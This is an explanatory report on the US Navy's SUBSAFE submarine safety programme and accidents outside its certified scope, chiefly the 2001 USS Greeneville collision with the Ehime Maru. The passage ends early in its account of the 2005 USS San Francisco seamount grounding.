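# Submarine Accidents Outside SUBSAFE's Certified Scope, from USS Greeneville to USS Connecticut

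## What SUBSAFE certifies and where its boundary runs

SUBSAFE is the United States Navy's submarine safety programme, created in 1963 after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank, killing everyone aboard. The Navy uses it to certify that each of its submarines will keep the sea out and can return to the surface if water gets in. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

Certified submarines have still had serious accidents. Between 2001 and 2021, at least six of them hit ships or undersea mountains, and people died in two of those accidents. Each time, the pressure hull held. This is the inner hull that keeps the sea out of the spaces where the crew lives and works. SUBSAFE's certified scope is the set of properties, parts and conditions that its certificate covers. It includes the hull but not how a crew navigates or how its officers command, which is where these crews went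 wrong.

### The loss of USS Thresher

The pressure hull is a thick steel cylinder built to withstand the water pressure at test depth, the greatest depth the Navy normally allows the boat. The main ballast tanks are outside it, towards the bow and stern. The crew fills them with water to dive and with air to surface. In an emergency blow, the crew forces high-pressure air into the tanks as fast as the pipes can carry it. While the propeller is turning, the crew can also drive the boat towards the surface by tilting the diving planes, which act on water roughly as wings act on air. A boat that takes on water at depth therefore needs propulsion or high-pressure air to surface, and preferably both.

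Thresher seems to have had neither watertight integrity nor the ability to recover from flooding when it sank on 10 April 1963. The submarine, the first of a fast, quiet, deep-diving class, had just finished nine months of work at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard. It was on a deep test dive about 200 miles off the New England coast, with 112 naval personnel and 17 civilians aboard.

Forty years later, in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told a House committee what the Navy thinks happened. He was then the admiral responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints (joints sealed with a silver alloy instead of a weld) exposed to full sea pressure. During the last shipyard period, inspectors checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the checks must not delay the boat. Fourteen per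 cent of those were below standard. If the other joints resembled those 145, Thresher sailed with more than 400 substandard joints.

One or more of the joints in the engine room probably failed. The crew could not get to the equipment they needed to stop the flooding. Salt water sprayed onto electrical components and shorted them, the reactor shut down, and the boat lost propulsion. The crew then tried to blow the ballast tanks, but the compressed air was damp, and ice formed where it passed through constrictions in the piping, restricting the flow. Air reached the tanks too slowly to lift the boat, which was growing heavier.

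The cause of USS Thresher's loss is in dispute. According to the U.S. Navy's *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher* (2020), the 1963 court of inquiry could not conclusively determine it. Bruce Rule, the Navy lieutenant who analysed the underwater sound recordings of the dive, discounted major flooding altogether. *55 Years After Thresher Disaster, Navy Still Keeps Secrets on Sub Loss* (2018) recounts his conclusion that an electrical failure had stopped the main coolant pumps and with them the reactor. After the court's records were released, the Daily Herald reported that the Navy stands by the court's findings.

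The dispute over how the sequence began matters less for SUBSAFE than one might expect, because on either account the reactor stopped and left the crew with only the air system, which was inadequate. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Navy engineers and senior submarine officers knew that Thresher's air supply and blow rate could not surface a flooding boat near test depth. The Daily Herald found in the released documents that the Navy had carried the ballast system over from older submarines and never tested it at greater depths. Thresher had nonetheless been at or near test depth at least 40 times, according to a U.S. Navy history page. Those dives gave the Navy good reason to trust the hull, but they did not show that the emergency blow would work.

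The investigators also looked beyond the pipework. In *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on accident prevention, MIT engineer Leveson (2011) credits them with asking why the defects existed. They found deficient specifications and deficient shipbuilding and maintenance practices. They also found that records of the work on the boat and of its critical materials were incomplete or missing, a finding that strongly influenced what came next.

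### What the Navy promises

The Navy immediately restricted the diving depth of all its submarines. On 3 June 1963, 54 days after the loss, it established SUBSAFE, and on 20 December it issued the certification criterion. It changed that criterion 37 times over the next 11 years, then codified it in 1974 as the Submarine Safety Requirements Manual.

Throughout its revisions, SUBSAFE's aim has been to provide, in Sullivan's words, "maximum reasonable assurance of watertight integrity and recovery capability". The Navy does not calculate a certified boat's chance of flooding in a given year. Leveson explains that the programme makes no use of probabilistic risk assessment, the usual method for producing such figures, because nobody can normally verify the result. Instead, the Navy sets requirements for every part that matters to flooding and recovery, and demands proof that each part met them.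 The assurance is "maximum" in the sense that nobody may trade a requirement away for cost or time, but only "reasonable" because a boat can satisfy every requirement and still meet a danger that the engineers who wrote them did not foresee.

### How a boat earns the certificate

The Navy certifies a submarine's design, material, fabrication and testing. The path of one length of seawater pipe into a new boat shows how the four fit together.

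Designers first place a pipe on drawings that show which components fall under SUBSAFE requirements. The shipyard then buys it under a contract that invokes those requirements. Inspectors check the pipe when it arrives, and the yard marks it and controls its storage and handling until a worker installs it, so that anyone can trace the installed pipe back to its contract. The yard may only weld it by a qualified procedure, and the welder must have trained and qualified in that procedure. Gauges and torque wrenches must be in a calibration programme. Technicians may then examine the weld by radiography or with magnetic particles. They test the finished system under pressure and operate it, and the whole boat eventually goes to sea for trials.

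At each of these steps, someone fills in and signs a record. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence, which Leveson defines as any statement of fact about the quality of a product or service based on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. Weld forms, pressure-test forms and records of approved departures from requirements all count, but an experienced foreman's opinion that a weld looks fine does not. Sullivan told the committee that without this evidence the Navy has no basis for certifying the boat, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

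The rule is strict, because even a perfect weld fails if its paperwork is lost. Thresher shows why the rule is needed. Nobody had checked about 2,850 of its joints with ultrasound, and although most may well have been sound, the shipyard had no way of knowing which.

Objective quality evidence proves that people complied with a requirement, but it cannot prove that the requirement was the right one. It is also no help where nobody can write a requirement that an inspector could check.

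When the work is finished, the manager responsible for building the submarine gathers the evidence required by a formal checklist and presents it to a senior certifying official. The official first clears the boat for sea trials only. The Navy reviews the evidence again after the trials before authorising unrestricted operations.

### How a boat keeps it

A certificate issued at delivery would soon become unreliable, because submarines spend decades in corrosive water and are taken apart and reassembled during that time. The Navy uses three tools to keep the certificate valid.

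Re-entry control governs any work that might disturb a certified part. To replace a valve in a seawater line, for example, a yard must authorise and plan the job beforehand, follow written instructions, have an independent party review the documents, and check the test records. The yard may not close the job until all of these certifications are complete. The process is meant to return the disturbed part to the condition the Navy originally certified.

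Parts also wear out even when nobody works on them, so the Navy requires periodic inspections and tests of critical items. This scheme began outside SUBSAFE in 1969, as a way to extend the operating cycle of USS Queenfish by a year. *NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange* (NASA, 2002), a study of what NASA could learn from the submarine force, reports that the Navy can forbid a boat to submerge if its inspections are out of date and nobody with the authority to grant a waiver has done so.

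The third tool is the audit, which until 1986 covered only individual boats. In the mid-1980s a run of incidents with SUBSAFE components prompted a senior review, which found what Sullivan called "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy responded by auditing organisations as well as boats, including its own headquarters, which now has to answer audit findings as shipyards do. A typical team has twenty to thirty members, about four-fifths of them from other places that do SUBSAFE work, and they come to learn as well as to check.

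This slackness set in about twenty years after Thresher, within the certified scope, among people whose entire job was certification. The programme recovered because it had the records and independent staff needed to detect the problem.

### Who can say no

By design, independent staff in three separate offices of Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), the Navy's engineering and shipbuilding command, share authority over each boat. Its members call this arrangement the three-legged stool.

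The programme managers build and maintain the submarines, and they answer for cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the engineering requirements and decides which designs are acceptable, and a programme manager may choose only among those. A manager who wants relief from a requirement must ask the technical authority in writing. The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and checks that the programme managers and the technical authority comply. Representatives of all three offices are in the room when the certification package reaches the official who will sign it, and any of them can halt the process until the others have dealt with the objection.

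The separation prevents the person under pressure to deliver the boat from also deciding that it is safe enough. NASA's team was struck by how well this held up under financial trouble, and summarised the programme's position as "no certification, no submarine".

### Where the boundary runs

This rigour applies inside what the Navy calls the SUBSAFE boundary, which covers the structures, systems and components critical to keeping water out or recovering from a flood. The Navy draws the boundary for each submarine class in diagrams called Boundary Books. A steering group of admirals and senior civilians defines the programme's scope. Sullivan mentioned that the Navy had redrawn the boundary after improving its submarines' ability to recover.

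The SUBSAFE boundary includes the pressure hull and its supporting structure, along with any system that contains seawater or is exposed to it, including the cooling pipes that run through the hull and the valves that shut them off. It also includes the emergency blow system, since that is the last means of recovery. After the loss of Thresher, the Navy also required controls that let the crew close seawater valves from a central panel, so that nobody would have to reach a valve in a flooding compartment.

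A crew uses steering and diving gear constantly in normal operation and also needs it to drive a flooding boat upward. The Navy had to consider both uses when it put computers between the crew and the planes, partly in the Seawolf class and then almost wholly in the Virginia class. NASA's team reported that Navy engineers wrote ten rules for software that affects critical functions such as flood control and emergency blow, under the overarching principle that software must never be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew. SUBSAFE therefore covers much of what makes the boat respond to the crew's steering, but not the crew's choice of course.

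The Navy deliberately leaves several hazards that could sink a submarine out of SUBSAFE. Sullivan listed fire, weapons and the nuclear reactor as the responsibility of other safety programmes, and Leveson adds occupational health. A separate review board certifies explosives and weapons systems, and a joint organisation of the Navy and the Department of Energy controls all reactor matters. The Navy still takes these hazards seriously. Its annual training for SUBSAFE staff covers a fatal 1988 fire aboard USS Bonefish and includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. According to Leveson, the Navy limits SUBSAFE's extra rigour to what a boat needs to get home so that people will accept it.

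Navigation is different because neither Sullivan nor Leveson mentions it. NASA's report has a chart of the major submarine hazards and the offices that manage them. The chart includes flooding, reactor accidents, weapons, electric shock, battery explosions, fire and undetected manufacturing faults. It omits collision and grounding (striking the sea floor or a feature of it, such as a seamount, an undersea mountain that does not reach the surface). The omission does not show that anybody considered navigation and rejected it, because the chart covers hazards that NAVSEA manages. NAVSEA designs, buys and maintains ships, and the fleet operates them.

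In the certification package, the Navy attests that the submarine's material condition is satisfactory, and all four areas of certification concern the design, manufacture and testing of physical things. The SUBSAFE manual addresses the crew to a limited extent, with human-factors requirements for maintaining critical systems and operating equipment in an emergency. Nothing in the programme as Sullivan, Leveson and NASA describe it would let an auditor reject a submarine because its officers misread a chart.

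### The people in the control room

SUBSAFE's boundary therefore excludes most of what happens in the control room, where a watch team drives the submarine. The commanding officer is responsible for the whole boat, including its safe navigation, whether or not he is in the room. During each watch, an officer of the deck orders the boat's course, speed and depth within the limits the commanding officer has set.

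The quartermaster of the watch plots the boat's position on the chart and compares the depths printed there with soundings, which are measurements of the water's depth taken with a fathometer. Submerged, the team has no window and usually no satellite fix, so it relies on an estimated position, the chart and the soundings to stay clear of the bottom. Sonar operators listen for other vessels, and somebody has to judge from the sound how far off each one is and which way it is heading. The crew calls any vessel it detects, by sonar, radar or periscope, a contact. A contact that the team misjudges or forgets may be directly overhead when the boat comes up.

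The Navy does examine crews on this work. Before a submarine deploys, senior officers must certify that its crew is ready. This certification is separate from SUBSAFE.

A single instrument can fall partly inside SUBSAFE's scope and partly outside it. A fathometer sends its pulse into the sea, so by NASA's description, any part of it exposed to seawater at the hull falls under SUBSAFE's requirements, and an auditor can trace that part's records back to the supplier. SUBSAFE does not certify whether the quartermaster notices that the displayed depth disagrees with the chart, or whether the officer of the deck slows the boat when the quartermaster reports it.

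## USS Greeneville and the Ehime Maru, 2001

On 9 February 2001 the attack submarine USS Greeneville surfaced underneath the Ehime Maru, a Japanese fisheries training ship, about nine miles south of Oahu, Hawaii. The Ehime Maru sank within minutes, and nine of the 35 people aboard died. The submarine had surfaced using an emergency blow, which SUBSAFE certifies as a means of recovering from flooding. The blow worked as designed, but Greeneville was not flooding. The captain had ordered it to show 16 civilian guests what the submarine could do.

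The Navy convened a court of inquiry eight days later, with three American admirals as members and a Japanese admiral as adviser. *Court of Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Collision* (Nathman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2001) set out 436 findings of fact. (This Sullivan is Rear Admiral Paul F. Sullivan, not the Paul E. Sullivan who described SUBSAFE to Congress.) The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, did not publish its *Marine Accident Brief* until 2005, partly because the captain and two of his officers at first declined to help.

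The two accounts agree on almost all the important times and distances. Greeneville had a new sonar computer that logged the boat's course, speed, depth and sonar data, and four groups working from those logs produced virtually identical tracks. The sonar audio was not recorded because the sonar crew had switched the recorder to playback that morning so that the guests could hear marine life, and forgot to switch it back.

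### The visitor cruise

The Navy takes civilians to sea to build public support. Greeneville was due to start a training voyage on 9 February, with civilian guests aboard for the first day. The crew asked for the weekend in port, so the Navy moved the voyage to 12 February but kept the guest cruise on the 9th. Navy instructions forbade sailing solely to accommodate guests, and Greeneville had no other mission that day.

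The captain, Commander Scott Waddle, sailed with 11 of his 17 officers and about three-quarters of his enlisted crew. Those left ashore for training included six sonar operators and their chief, who had recently said that his team needed practice at working out the range of other ships. At 9 of the 13 watch stations in the forward part of the boat that afternoon, the person on duty was not the one on the official list. One of the three people in the sonar room was a trainee, and nobody had been told to supervise him.

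Before the boat left the pier, the navigator found that the sonar repeater had failed. This screen near the periscopes copied the sonar room's displays and let the officer of the deck follow other vessels without leaving the control room. Under Navy rules the fault was too minor to keep the boat in port. Waddle initialled the entry in the fault log and assumed that his officers would walk to the sonar room more often, but nobody made it a procedure. The officer of the deck who took over at 11:43 did not return to the sonar room after his pre-watch checks.

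The guests could not all fit in the officers' dining room, so the crew served lunch in two sittings, and the second ended at 12:45. By then the first demonstration was 15 minutes late. The submarine was due to finish the demonstrations with an emergency blow at 13:00 and reach a meeting point off Pearl Harbor at 14:00. When the executive officer, the second-in-command, went to remind Waddle of the time, he found him signing photographs for the guests. "Well, I guess we are going to be late," Waddle said. The demonstrations began at about 13:16.

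At about 13:00 the boat lost a second aid when the fire control technician stopped updating the contact evaluation plot, a large paper graph on the control room wall that showed the bearing of each vessel over time. Waddle's standing orders required the technician to keep it up at all times, but guests stood between him and the paper, and he thought the coming manoeuvres would make the task impossible. He told nobody, and none of the officers noticed. He later told the NTSB that he had never kept up the plot with civilians in the control room, on Greeneville or any other boat.

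Nobody had to inspect the plot before Greeneville could surface, whereas a missing form stops certification inside the SUBSAFE boundary.

### How a submarine finds the range of a ship it cannot see

A submerged submarine tracks other vessels mainly by listening. Passive sonar picks up a ship's noise and shows its bearing, the direction the sound comes from, but not how far away the ship is. To measure the distance, the crew could send out a pulse and time the echo. According to Nathman and colleagues, submarines rarely do this to find surface ships because the results depend on water conditions, the echoes can suggest ships that do not exist, and the noise interferes with the passive sonar.

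The crew therefore works out the range from the way the bearing changes, a method the Navy calls target motion analysis. Picture a line from the submarine to the ship. Movement along the line changes the range but leaves the bearing alone. Movement across the line swings it round, and the longer the line, the more slowly it swings:

bearing rate = cross-line relative speed ÷ range

The result is in radians, and one radian is about 57.3 degrees. For example, the ship and the submarine might be moving relative to each other at 5 knots, or about 169 yards a minute, across the line between them. At a range of 2,500 yards, the bearing changes by 169 ÷ 2,500 = 0.068 radians a minute, or about 3.9 degrees. At 20,000 yards, roughly ten nautical miles, the same movement changes it by only 0.5 degrees a minute. A fast-changing bearing almost always means a close ship, so sonar operators have to report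 it immediately.

A slowly changing bearing is much harder to interpret. It may come from a distant ship, or from a close one with little relative movement across the line of sight. At 2,500 yards, a cross-line speed of just over half a knot gives the same 0.5 degrees a minute as 5 knots at 20,000 yards. If a ship is coming straight down the line, its bearing doesn't change at all, however near it gets. A steady bearing and a shrinking range mean a collision, but passive sonar shows only the bearing.

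The submarine can settle the matter by manoeuvring. Call the ship's unknown speed across the line v, the submarine's known speed across it u₁ on one course and u₂ on the next, and the range R. The bearing rate is (v − u₁) ÷ R on the first course and (v − u₂) ÷ R on the second. Subtracting one from the other removes v, which leaves

R = (u₁ − u₂) ÷ (second bearing rate − first bearing rate)

This holds if the ship keeps its course and speed and the range changes little in between. If the submarine switches from 5 knots across the line of sight in one direction to 5 knots in the other, the bearing rate changes by about 7.7 degrees a minute for a ship at 2,500 yards and about 1 degree a minute for a ship at 20,000 yards.

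The fire control technician, whose computer also aims weapons, enters a guess at the ship's course, speed and range. The computer predicts the resulting bearings, and he adjusts the guess until they match the sonar bearings. The Navy calls the result a solution. Many wrong solutions fit the bearings if the submarine has held only one course, so Navy practice calls for at least two courses, or legs, of about three minutes each, at a steady depth and about 10 knots.

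The second leg also lets the crew check the baffles, the arc behind the submarine where its own noise masks other sounds. The crew has to turn the submarine to hear what is there.

### Contact S-13

Greeneville's sonar first picked up the Ehime Maru at 12:32, almost due north and about 20 nautical miles away. It was the thirteenth sonar contact of the day, so the crew called it S-13. From about 12:57 the Ehime Maru was heading south-south-east at 11 knots on autopilot. Greeneville was heading north, so the two were approaching nearly head-on.

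The officer of the deck made only one significant turn before the demonstrations, at 12:40, to listen behind the boat. The turn put S-13 into the baffles, and the crew lost it for 13 minutes. Three contacts were easy for this crew to track. The fire control technician had previously tracked more than 40 at once with help. But nobody used the quiet half-hour to drive a second leg and locate the ships, and neither the sonar supervisor nor the technician recommended one.

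The technician first entered cautious solutions in which S-13 was approaching. At about 12:58 he changed the solution to show the ship moving away. The NTSB found that he had no analysis to support the change. He and the sonar supervisor had both assumed that the slowly changing bearing meant local traffic near the coast. Waddle visited the sonar room shortly before the demonstrations, and the supervisor told him that the contacts were distant and close to land.

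The crew then made steep climbs and dives, followed by hard turns at high speed. The technician did not revise his solution for S-13 for 23 minutes, so the computer kept projecting that the ship was moving away. The table compares the computer's ranges with those the two inquiries later reconstructed.

| Time | Range in the fire control system | Direction in the system | Actual range of the Ehime Maru |
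|---|---|---|---|
| 13:14 | 15,000 yards | moving away | about 15,000 yards |
| 13:25 | 14,000 yards | moving away | about 10,000 yards |
| 13:31 | 14,000 yards | moving away | about 6,000 yards |
| 13:33 | 15,000 yards | moving away | about 5,000 yards |
| 13:37 | 16,000 yards | moving away | under 3,000 yards |
| 13:37:48 | 4,000 yards | approaching | 2,510 yards |
| 13:40 | 3,000 yards | approaching | about 2,240 yards |

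At 13:14 the system had the correct range but the wrong direction. That error alone put it off by about 13,000 yards 23 minutes later.

### Five minutes to periscope depth

Before an emergency blow for training, the crew goes up to periscope depth, about 60 feet, to check that the sea above is clear. At 13:31, as the last turn ended, Waddle told the officer of the deck to reach that depth in five minutes. Waddle's standing orders required at least eight minutes for a list of 16 actions and checks. He later said he doubted any of his experienced officers could have done it in five, and that he had wanted to give a slow and methodical young officer a goal. The boat got there in about seven minutes only because the crew skipped much of the list.

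Greeneville's crew first shortened the leg, staying on a course of 340 degrees, a little west of north, for 91 seconds instead of three minutes. The submarine was climbing from 400 feet and slowing from 18 knots for most of that time, so the sonar had only about 20 seconds of steady running.

The raw bearings of S-13 were changing by 6 degrees a minute, which was evidence that the ship was closer than the 15,000 yards estimated by the fire control system. By the formula above, a ship at that range could produce that rate only with a cross-line speed of about 47 knots, more than Greeneville and an ordinary ship could have reached together. Neither the operators nor the executive officer, who was looking over their shoulders, noticed the rate. The high-speed turns had left lines across the sonar displays that the supervisor compared to spaghetti, and a bearing changing at that rate moves only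 2 degrees in 20 seconds.

Nathman and colleagues concluded that if the boat had held the course for three minutes, the bearing rate would have risen to 11 degrees a minute and the operators would have recognised a close contact. The NTSB calculated that extending both legs to three minutes would have produced average rates of about 7 degrees a minute on the first and 4 on the second, with a total bearing change of about 50 degrees, compared with about 10 on the actual track. Their figures differ somewhat, but both concluded that the extra time would have revealed the ship.

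Waddle instead turned the boat to 120 degrees, roughly south-east, to listen behind it. The turn happened to put Greeneville on a collision course with the Ehime Maru. Both vessels were now moving eastwards across the line between them at about the same rate, so the bearing hardly changed. The crew took the steady bearing as further evidence that S-13 was far away.

As the turn began, sonar picked up a new contact, S-14. The fire control technician heard the sonar supervisor report it, but Waddle and the officer of the deck still thought they had only the two earlier contacts. A contact found during a turn generally needs another leg. The executive officer was surprised when Waddle ordered the boat up without another leg, but assumed that the others had enough information. Waddle had announced that he had "a good feel for the contact picture", and the technician assumed this included S-14.

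The officer of the deck skipped the briefing where he should have reviewed the contacts with the sonar supervisor and the fire control technician. He also never made the report that the captain is supposed to rely on when giving permission to ascend. He told the NTSB that he would normally never omit the briefing, but that the captain, the executive officer and the chief of staff of the Pacific submarine force were all in the room. The chief of staff thought things were moving faster than he would have liked, but he did not want to interrupt in front of the guests and planned to raise the matter in port.

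At 13:37:48, with the boat already rising, the technician updated his estimate for S-13. A range of 4,000 yards and an approaching course fitted the bearings well, because the computer had kept the data from the short leg that nobody had been able to read on the screen. The actual range was 2,510 yards. Waddle's standing orders required the technician to report any contact at 4,000 yards or less, but the technician did not report S-13. He told the court that he was concentrating on S-14 and setting up the periscope's video display, and did not notice that the estimated range had dropped by more than 10,000 yards.

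### The periscope search and the blow

The periscope was the last independent check and the only one that did not rely on sound. Navy procedure calls for more than three minutes of searching when a submarine first reaches periscope depth, but Greeneville stayed there for 66 seconds.

The officer of the deck made three quick sweeps and reported no close contacts. He was starting the next stage when Waddle took the periscope from him. Waddle made a sweep, had the boat raised two feet, and looked for 16 seconds along the bearings where he believed the two contacts were. Normally the fire control technician would have read out the exact bearings, but Waddle did not ask for them. Meanwhile, the radio operators were listening for ships' radar and heard no strong signal. Nathman and colleagues judged that the Ehime Maru's radar would have registered as close if the operators had listened longer.

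The Ehime Maru was hard to see. It was white, the horizon was hazy, waves were hitting the periscope, and only half of the ship's length was visible at that angle. That morning the navigator had trouble finding a white trawler again at 8,000 yards, but he did not tell the officer who relieved him. Even so, the Ehime Maru was only about 2,300 yards away, and the court believed a proper search would have found it.

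Waddle then ordered an unannounced emergency dive as a training drill. During the dive, the technician noticed that the computer showed S-13 at 3,000 yards. He had just heard two officers say nothing was in sight and had seen nothing on the video display himself, so he decided the computer was wrong and the range was really 9,000 yards. He entered that figure about 30 seconds after the collision, and the computer then gave S-13 a speed of 99 knots.

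A second check is valuable when it can contradict the first, but Waddle and the technician each used the other's work to dismiss a warning. Waddle searched briefly because he thought sonar had shown the ships to be far away, and the technician discarded the sonar range because Waddle had searched and found nothing.

At 400 feet the crew prepared for the blow. Waddle put one guest at the steering controls, another at the air valves and a third at the alarm, each with a qualified sailor alongside. He had ordered a turn towards Pearl Harbor, which pointed the boat at both S-13 and S-14. At 13:42:25 the guest and the sailor opened the valves together, and air at 4,500 pounds per square inch rushed into the main ballast tanks for ten seconds. Nobody could then have stopped the boat from surfacing, and fifty seconds later it came up under the Ehime Maru.

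The submarine hit the ship with the part of its hull just behind the sail, the tower on top. Its upper rudder, which the Navy had strengthened for breaking through ice, then cut through the ship's bottom from side to side. The ship lost all power within five seconds and sank, stern first, within about five minutes. Survivors climbed into life rafts, but the sea was too rough for the submarine's crew to take them aboard, and Coast Guard boats picked up all 26. Four of the nine dead were high-school students. That autumn, after a salvage ship raised the wreck from 2,000 feet, Navy and Japanese divers recovered eight bodies. They never found the ninth.

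### A certified function that caused harm

Nobody on the submarine was injured. Repairs to the submarine cost $1.44 million. The Ehime Maru was a total loss at $8.8 million, and recovering it cost another $60 million. Inspectors found tiles torn from the submarine's hull, and dents and a puncture in the rudder's metal skin. The crew found no flooding. One seal on the propeller shaft failed, but the backup seal held.

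Everything inside SUBSAFE's certified scope performed well that day. When Thresher's crew tried to blow their ballast tanks, the air did not reach the tanks fast enough, but Greeneville's system worked as the crew intended. Nathman and colleagues record that Waddle had been confident it would operate as designed.

An emergency blow has to lift a heavy submarine quickly without depending on its engines. A crew that is taking on water has no reason to stop the ascent halfway, and accepts the chance of hitting something above because the alternative is to sink. The same qualities made the blow dangerous on 9 February, when the Greeneville was in no danger of sinking and had no such reason to accept the risk. A more reliable blow system would not have helped the Ehime Maru, which might have been spared if the blow had failed.

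The emergency blow is not in itself unsafe. Submarines must perform one every year as a maintenance requirement, and Pacific crews had commonly demonstrated it to guests. The court worried that the public would come to see surfacing as inherently dangerous, and insisted that the crew could have avoided the collision by following existing procedures. The blow is safe for other vessels when the sea above is clear, but SUBSAFE certifies only that the air will reach the tanks. The crew is responsible for checking for ships overhead, using briefings, periscope sweeps and the legs steered to track sonar contacts.

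Everyone who died was on the Ehime Maru. The 123 people in the submarine were protected by a hull and a recovery system that the Navy had certified, as well as by whatever care its crew took. The 35 people on the Ehime Maru depended on the submarine crew's care alone. Under the Navy's own rules, a submerged submarine is solely responsible for avoiding a collision, and the ship's crew could have done nothing to prevent this one. The ship's radar was on, its master had seen no other vessel nearby, and the court found no fault on his part.

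The Ehime Maru had a double bottom and watertight bulkheads that met the international standard for its size, which is meant to keep a vessel afloat after moderate damage. But the submarine's rudder opened several compartments at once, including the engine room and a stairwell that let water rise straight to the upper decks. The NTSB considered the damage so unusual that designing small ships to survive it would be impractical. If that is right, the only realistic way to protect the ship was to stop the submarine from coming up beneath it.

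### What caused the collision, and the part the guests played

The court found three principal causes: the urgency that Waddle had created, his disregard of standard procedures and his own standing orders, and the failure of the people tracking contacts to share what they knew. It also found that no equipment failure directly contributed. Waddle told the NTSB that he would probably not have made his errors if the sonar repeater had been working. That is possible, since the repeater would have shown him the contacts, but he had been in the sonar room to look at the same displays, and they were unreadable just after the turns.

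The NTSB gave as the probable cause inadequate interaction among the captain, the officer of the deck, the fire control technician and the sonar supervisor, which led to poor contact analysis and a rushed ascent, together with the captain's decision to order the blow. It differed from the court mostly in emphasis, putting communication first. Waddle was a popular and skilful captain who liked to direct difficult manoeuvres himself. A Navy training officer told the NTSB that the crew inherently trusted him and did not speak up when they should have. The navigator had warned Waddle a month before the collision that his officers were losing practice because he did so much himself.

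The inquiries disagree more about the guests. Nathman and colleagues concluded that the guests behaved properly, that the three at the controls did not cause the collision, and that the group's presence contributed only indirectly, by hindering the flow of information. The NTSB listed the failure of the crew, especially the captain, to manage the guests as a contributing cause.

The testimony supports both views. The fire control technician told the court that the guests did not interfere with his duties, yet he gave their presence as one reason for abandoning the plot. The officer of the deck said he did not have free access to the fire control screens, though he got close enough to look at them. The control room held between 25 and 30 people, fewer than the 31 the Navy stations there for battle, so crowding alone cannot explain much. In the NTSB's view, abandoning the plot did not change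 the outcome, because neither Waddle nor the officer of the deck tried to read it.

The guests mattered most as the reason for the schedule and the blow. Without them, Greeneville would have stayed in port that Friday. Waddle told the court that he had accepted being late and was not rushing, but according to the NTSB, he indicated in his 2003 autobiography that he had hurried because the guests had to be back for an appointment. The NTSB's *Collision between the U.S. Navy Submarine USS Greeneville and Japanese Motor Vessel*, a short summary of the case, describes the blow as a demonstration for the visitors. That was almost certainly its main purpose, although Waddle also mentioned its training value.

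### Discipline and changes

The court recommended against a court-martial for Waddle because it found negligence but no criminal intent. An admiral instead heard his case at a disciplinary hearing called a mast, and found him guilty of dereliction of duty and negligently hazarding a vessel. The Navy removed him from command, and he retired that October. The officer of the deck received counselling at a similar hearing, and the fire control technician had a hearing for failing to report the closing contact. The executive officer, the sonar supervisor and the senior enlisted man aboard received admonishments. The technician and the sonar supervisor also had to requalify before supervising another watch at sea.

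The court's 26 recommendations covered watchkeeping, oversight, visitors and rescue. None concerned the hull, the ballast tanks or the air system, since nothing had gone wrong with them. Within months the Pacific submarine force ordered that a qualified operator supervise each trainee on sonar watch. New rules for visitor cruises in 2003 required crews to assign escorts who have no other job and allowed civilians to operate equipment only with the force commander's approval. The force also advises captains to send guests to the mess while the boat prepares for periscope depth. The Navy made the collision a case study that the officers of every submarine must work through each year.

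The most far-reaching change addressed a weakness that existed well before the cruise. The Navy had taken Greeneville out of the normal deployment rotation in 1998 to fit equipment for carrying special forces. A year later it tied crews' tactical examinations to that rotation, so nobody had formally examined this crew's tactical skills for more than two years. The squadron responsible for the boat had also lost staff and was busy with another submarine in trouble. Squadron staff who visited Greeneville saw a clean boat and a happy crew, but an officer at Pacific submarine headquarters told the NTSB that a detailed look at fundamental practices would have revealed "the harbingers of problems".

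After the collision, the Navy began to examine every crew regularly, whether or not its boat was about to deploy. Squadron commanders now spend two weeks early in the training cycle assessing basic skills, then return months later to check that the crew has corrected its weaknesses. By early 2002, problems found in these inspections had delayed the departure of two or three submarines.

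## USS San Francisco, 2005

On 8 January 2005 the attack submarine USS San Francisco ran into a seamount about 360 miles southeast of Guam while traveling at flank speed, its maximum, at a depth of 525 feet. The impact killed one sailor, injured most of the other 136 people aboard, and wrecked the bow. The pressure hull and the reactor survived, and the crew brought the boat back to Guam 52 hours later.

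The Greeneville collision took shape in less than an hour. San Francisco's crew made its most serious mistakes before it left port.

The Navy released its 124-page command investigation in May, and McMichael (2005) described it in detail in *Official report* for Navy Times. The investigators blamed only the captain, Commander Kevin Mooney, and his navigation team. But the Navy had blacked out nearly everything about how its headquarters ashore prepared and approved the route, so outsiders cannot judge whether headquarters was also at fault.

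### A route drawn ashore

San Francisco was due to leave Guam on 7 January for a port visit to Brisbane, Australia. On 4 January the headquarters that controls submarines in the western Pacific sent the boat a transit order, called a subnote. It listed the points the boat had to reach, when to reach them, and the average speed.

The order also assigned the boat a moving haven, an area of sea that advances along the route with the submarine. The headquarters keeps other friendly submarines out of it. Hamilton (2005), citing unnamed Navy sources in *Navy Faults navigational procedures In crash Of Sub*, reports that the Navy also keeps towed sonar arrays out.

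Mooney was uneasy when he first saw the track because he knew the Caroline Islands as a difficult region. He felt better once he considered that he would be in the middle of a 40-mile-wide haven with no navigation hazards. The assistant navigator was reassured when a contact at headquarters told him that other submarines had used the track.

The lack of a warning in the order was little evidence that the seabed was safe, because the order listed no navigation hazards of any kind and the haven protected the boat from other submarines. Earlier boats' safe passage was also little evidence, since a boat could have passed a mile or two from the seamount without anyone aboard knowing it was there.

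The order also reached San Francisco late, about two and a half days before sailing, when the headquarters' standard was three to five. The assistant navigator complained that the crew's review would break down without more time.

### Two charts of the same water

The team planned the voyage on chart E2202, part of a series of bottom contour charts that are not available to the public. The Navy considers the series the most complete and accurate for underwater navigation, according to CBS News' *Who's To Blame For Sub Accident?*. E2202 showed a flat bottom under roughly 6,000 feet of water where the boat hit the seamount.

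Mapmakers draw depth contours from soundings and estimate the depth where no ship has taken one. A mountain between two ships' tracks can go unrecorded, and on the chart the gap then looks much like a surveyed plain. In *Submarine Crashes into Uncharted Seamount*, a teaching case for mapping professionals, Wright, DiBiase and Harvey (2009) point out how few soundings the Navy's chartmakers had for this part of the Pacific.

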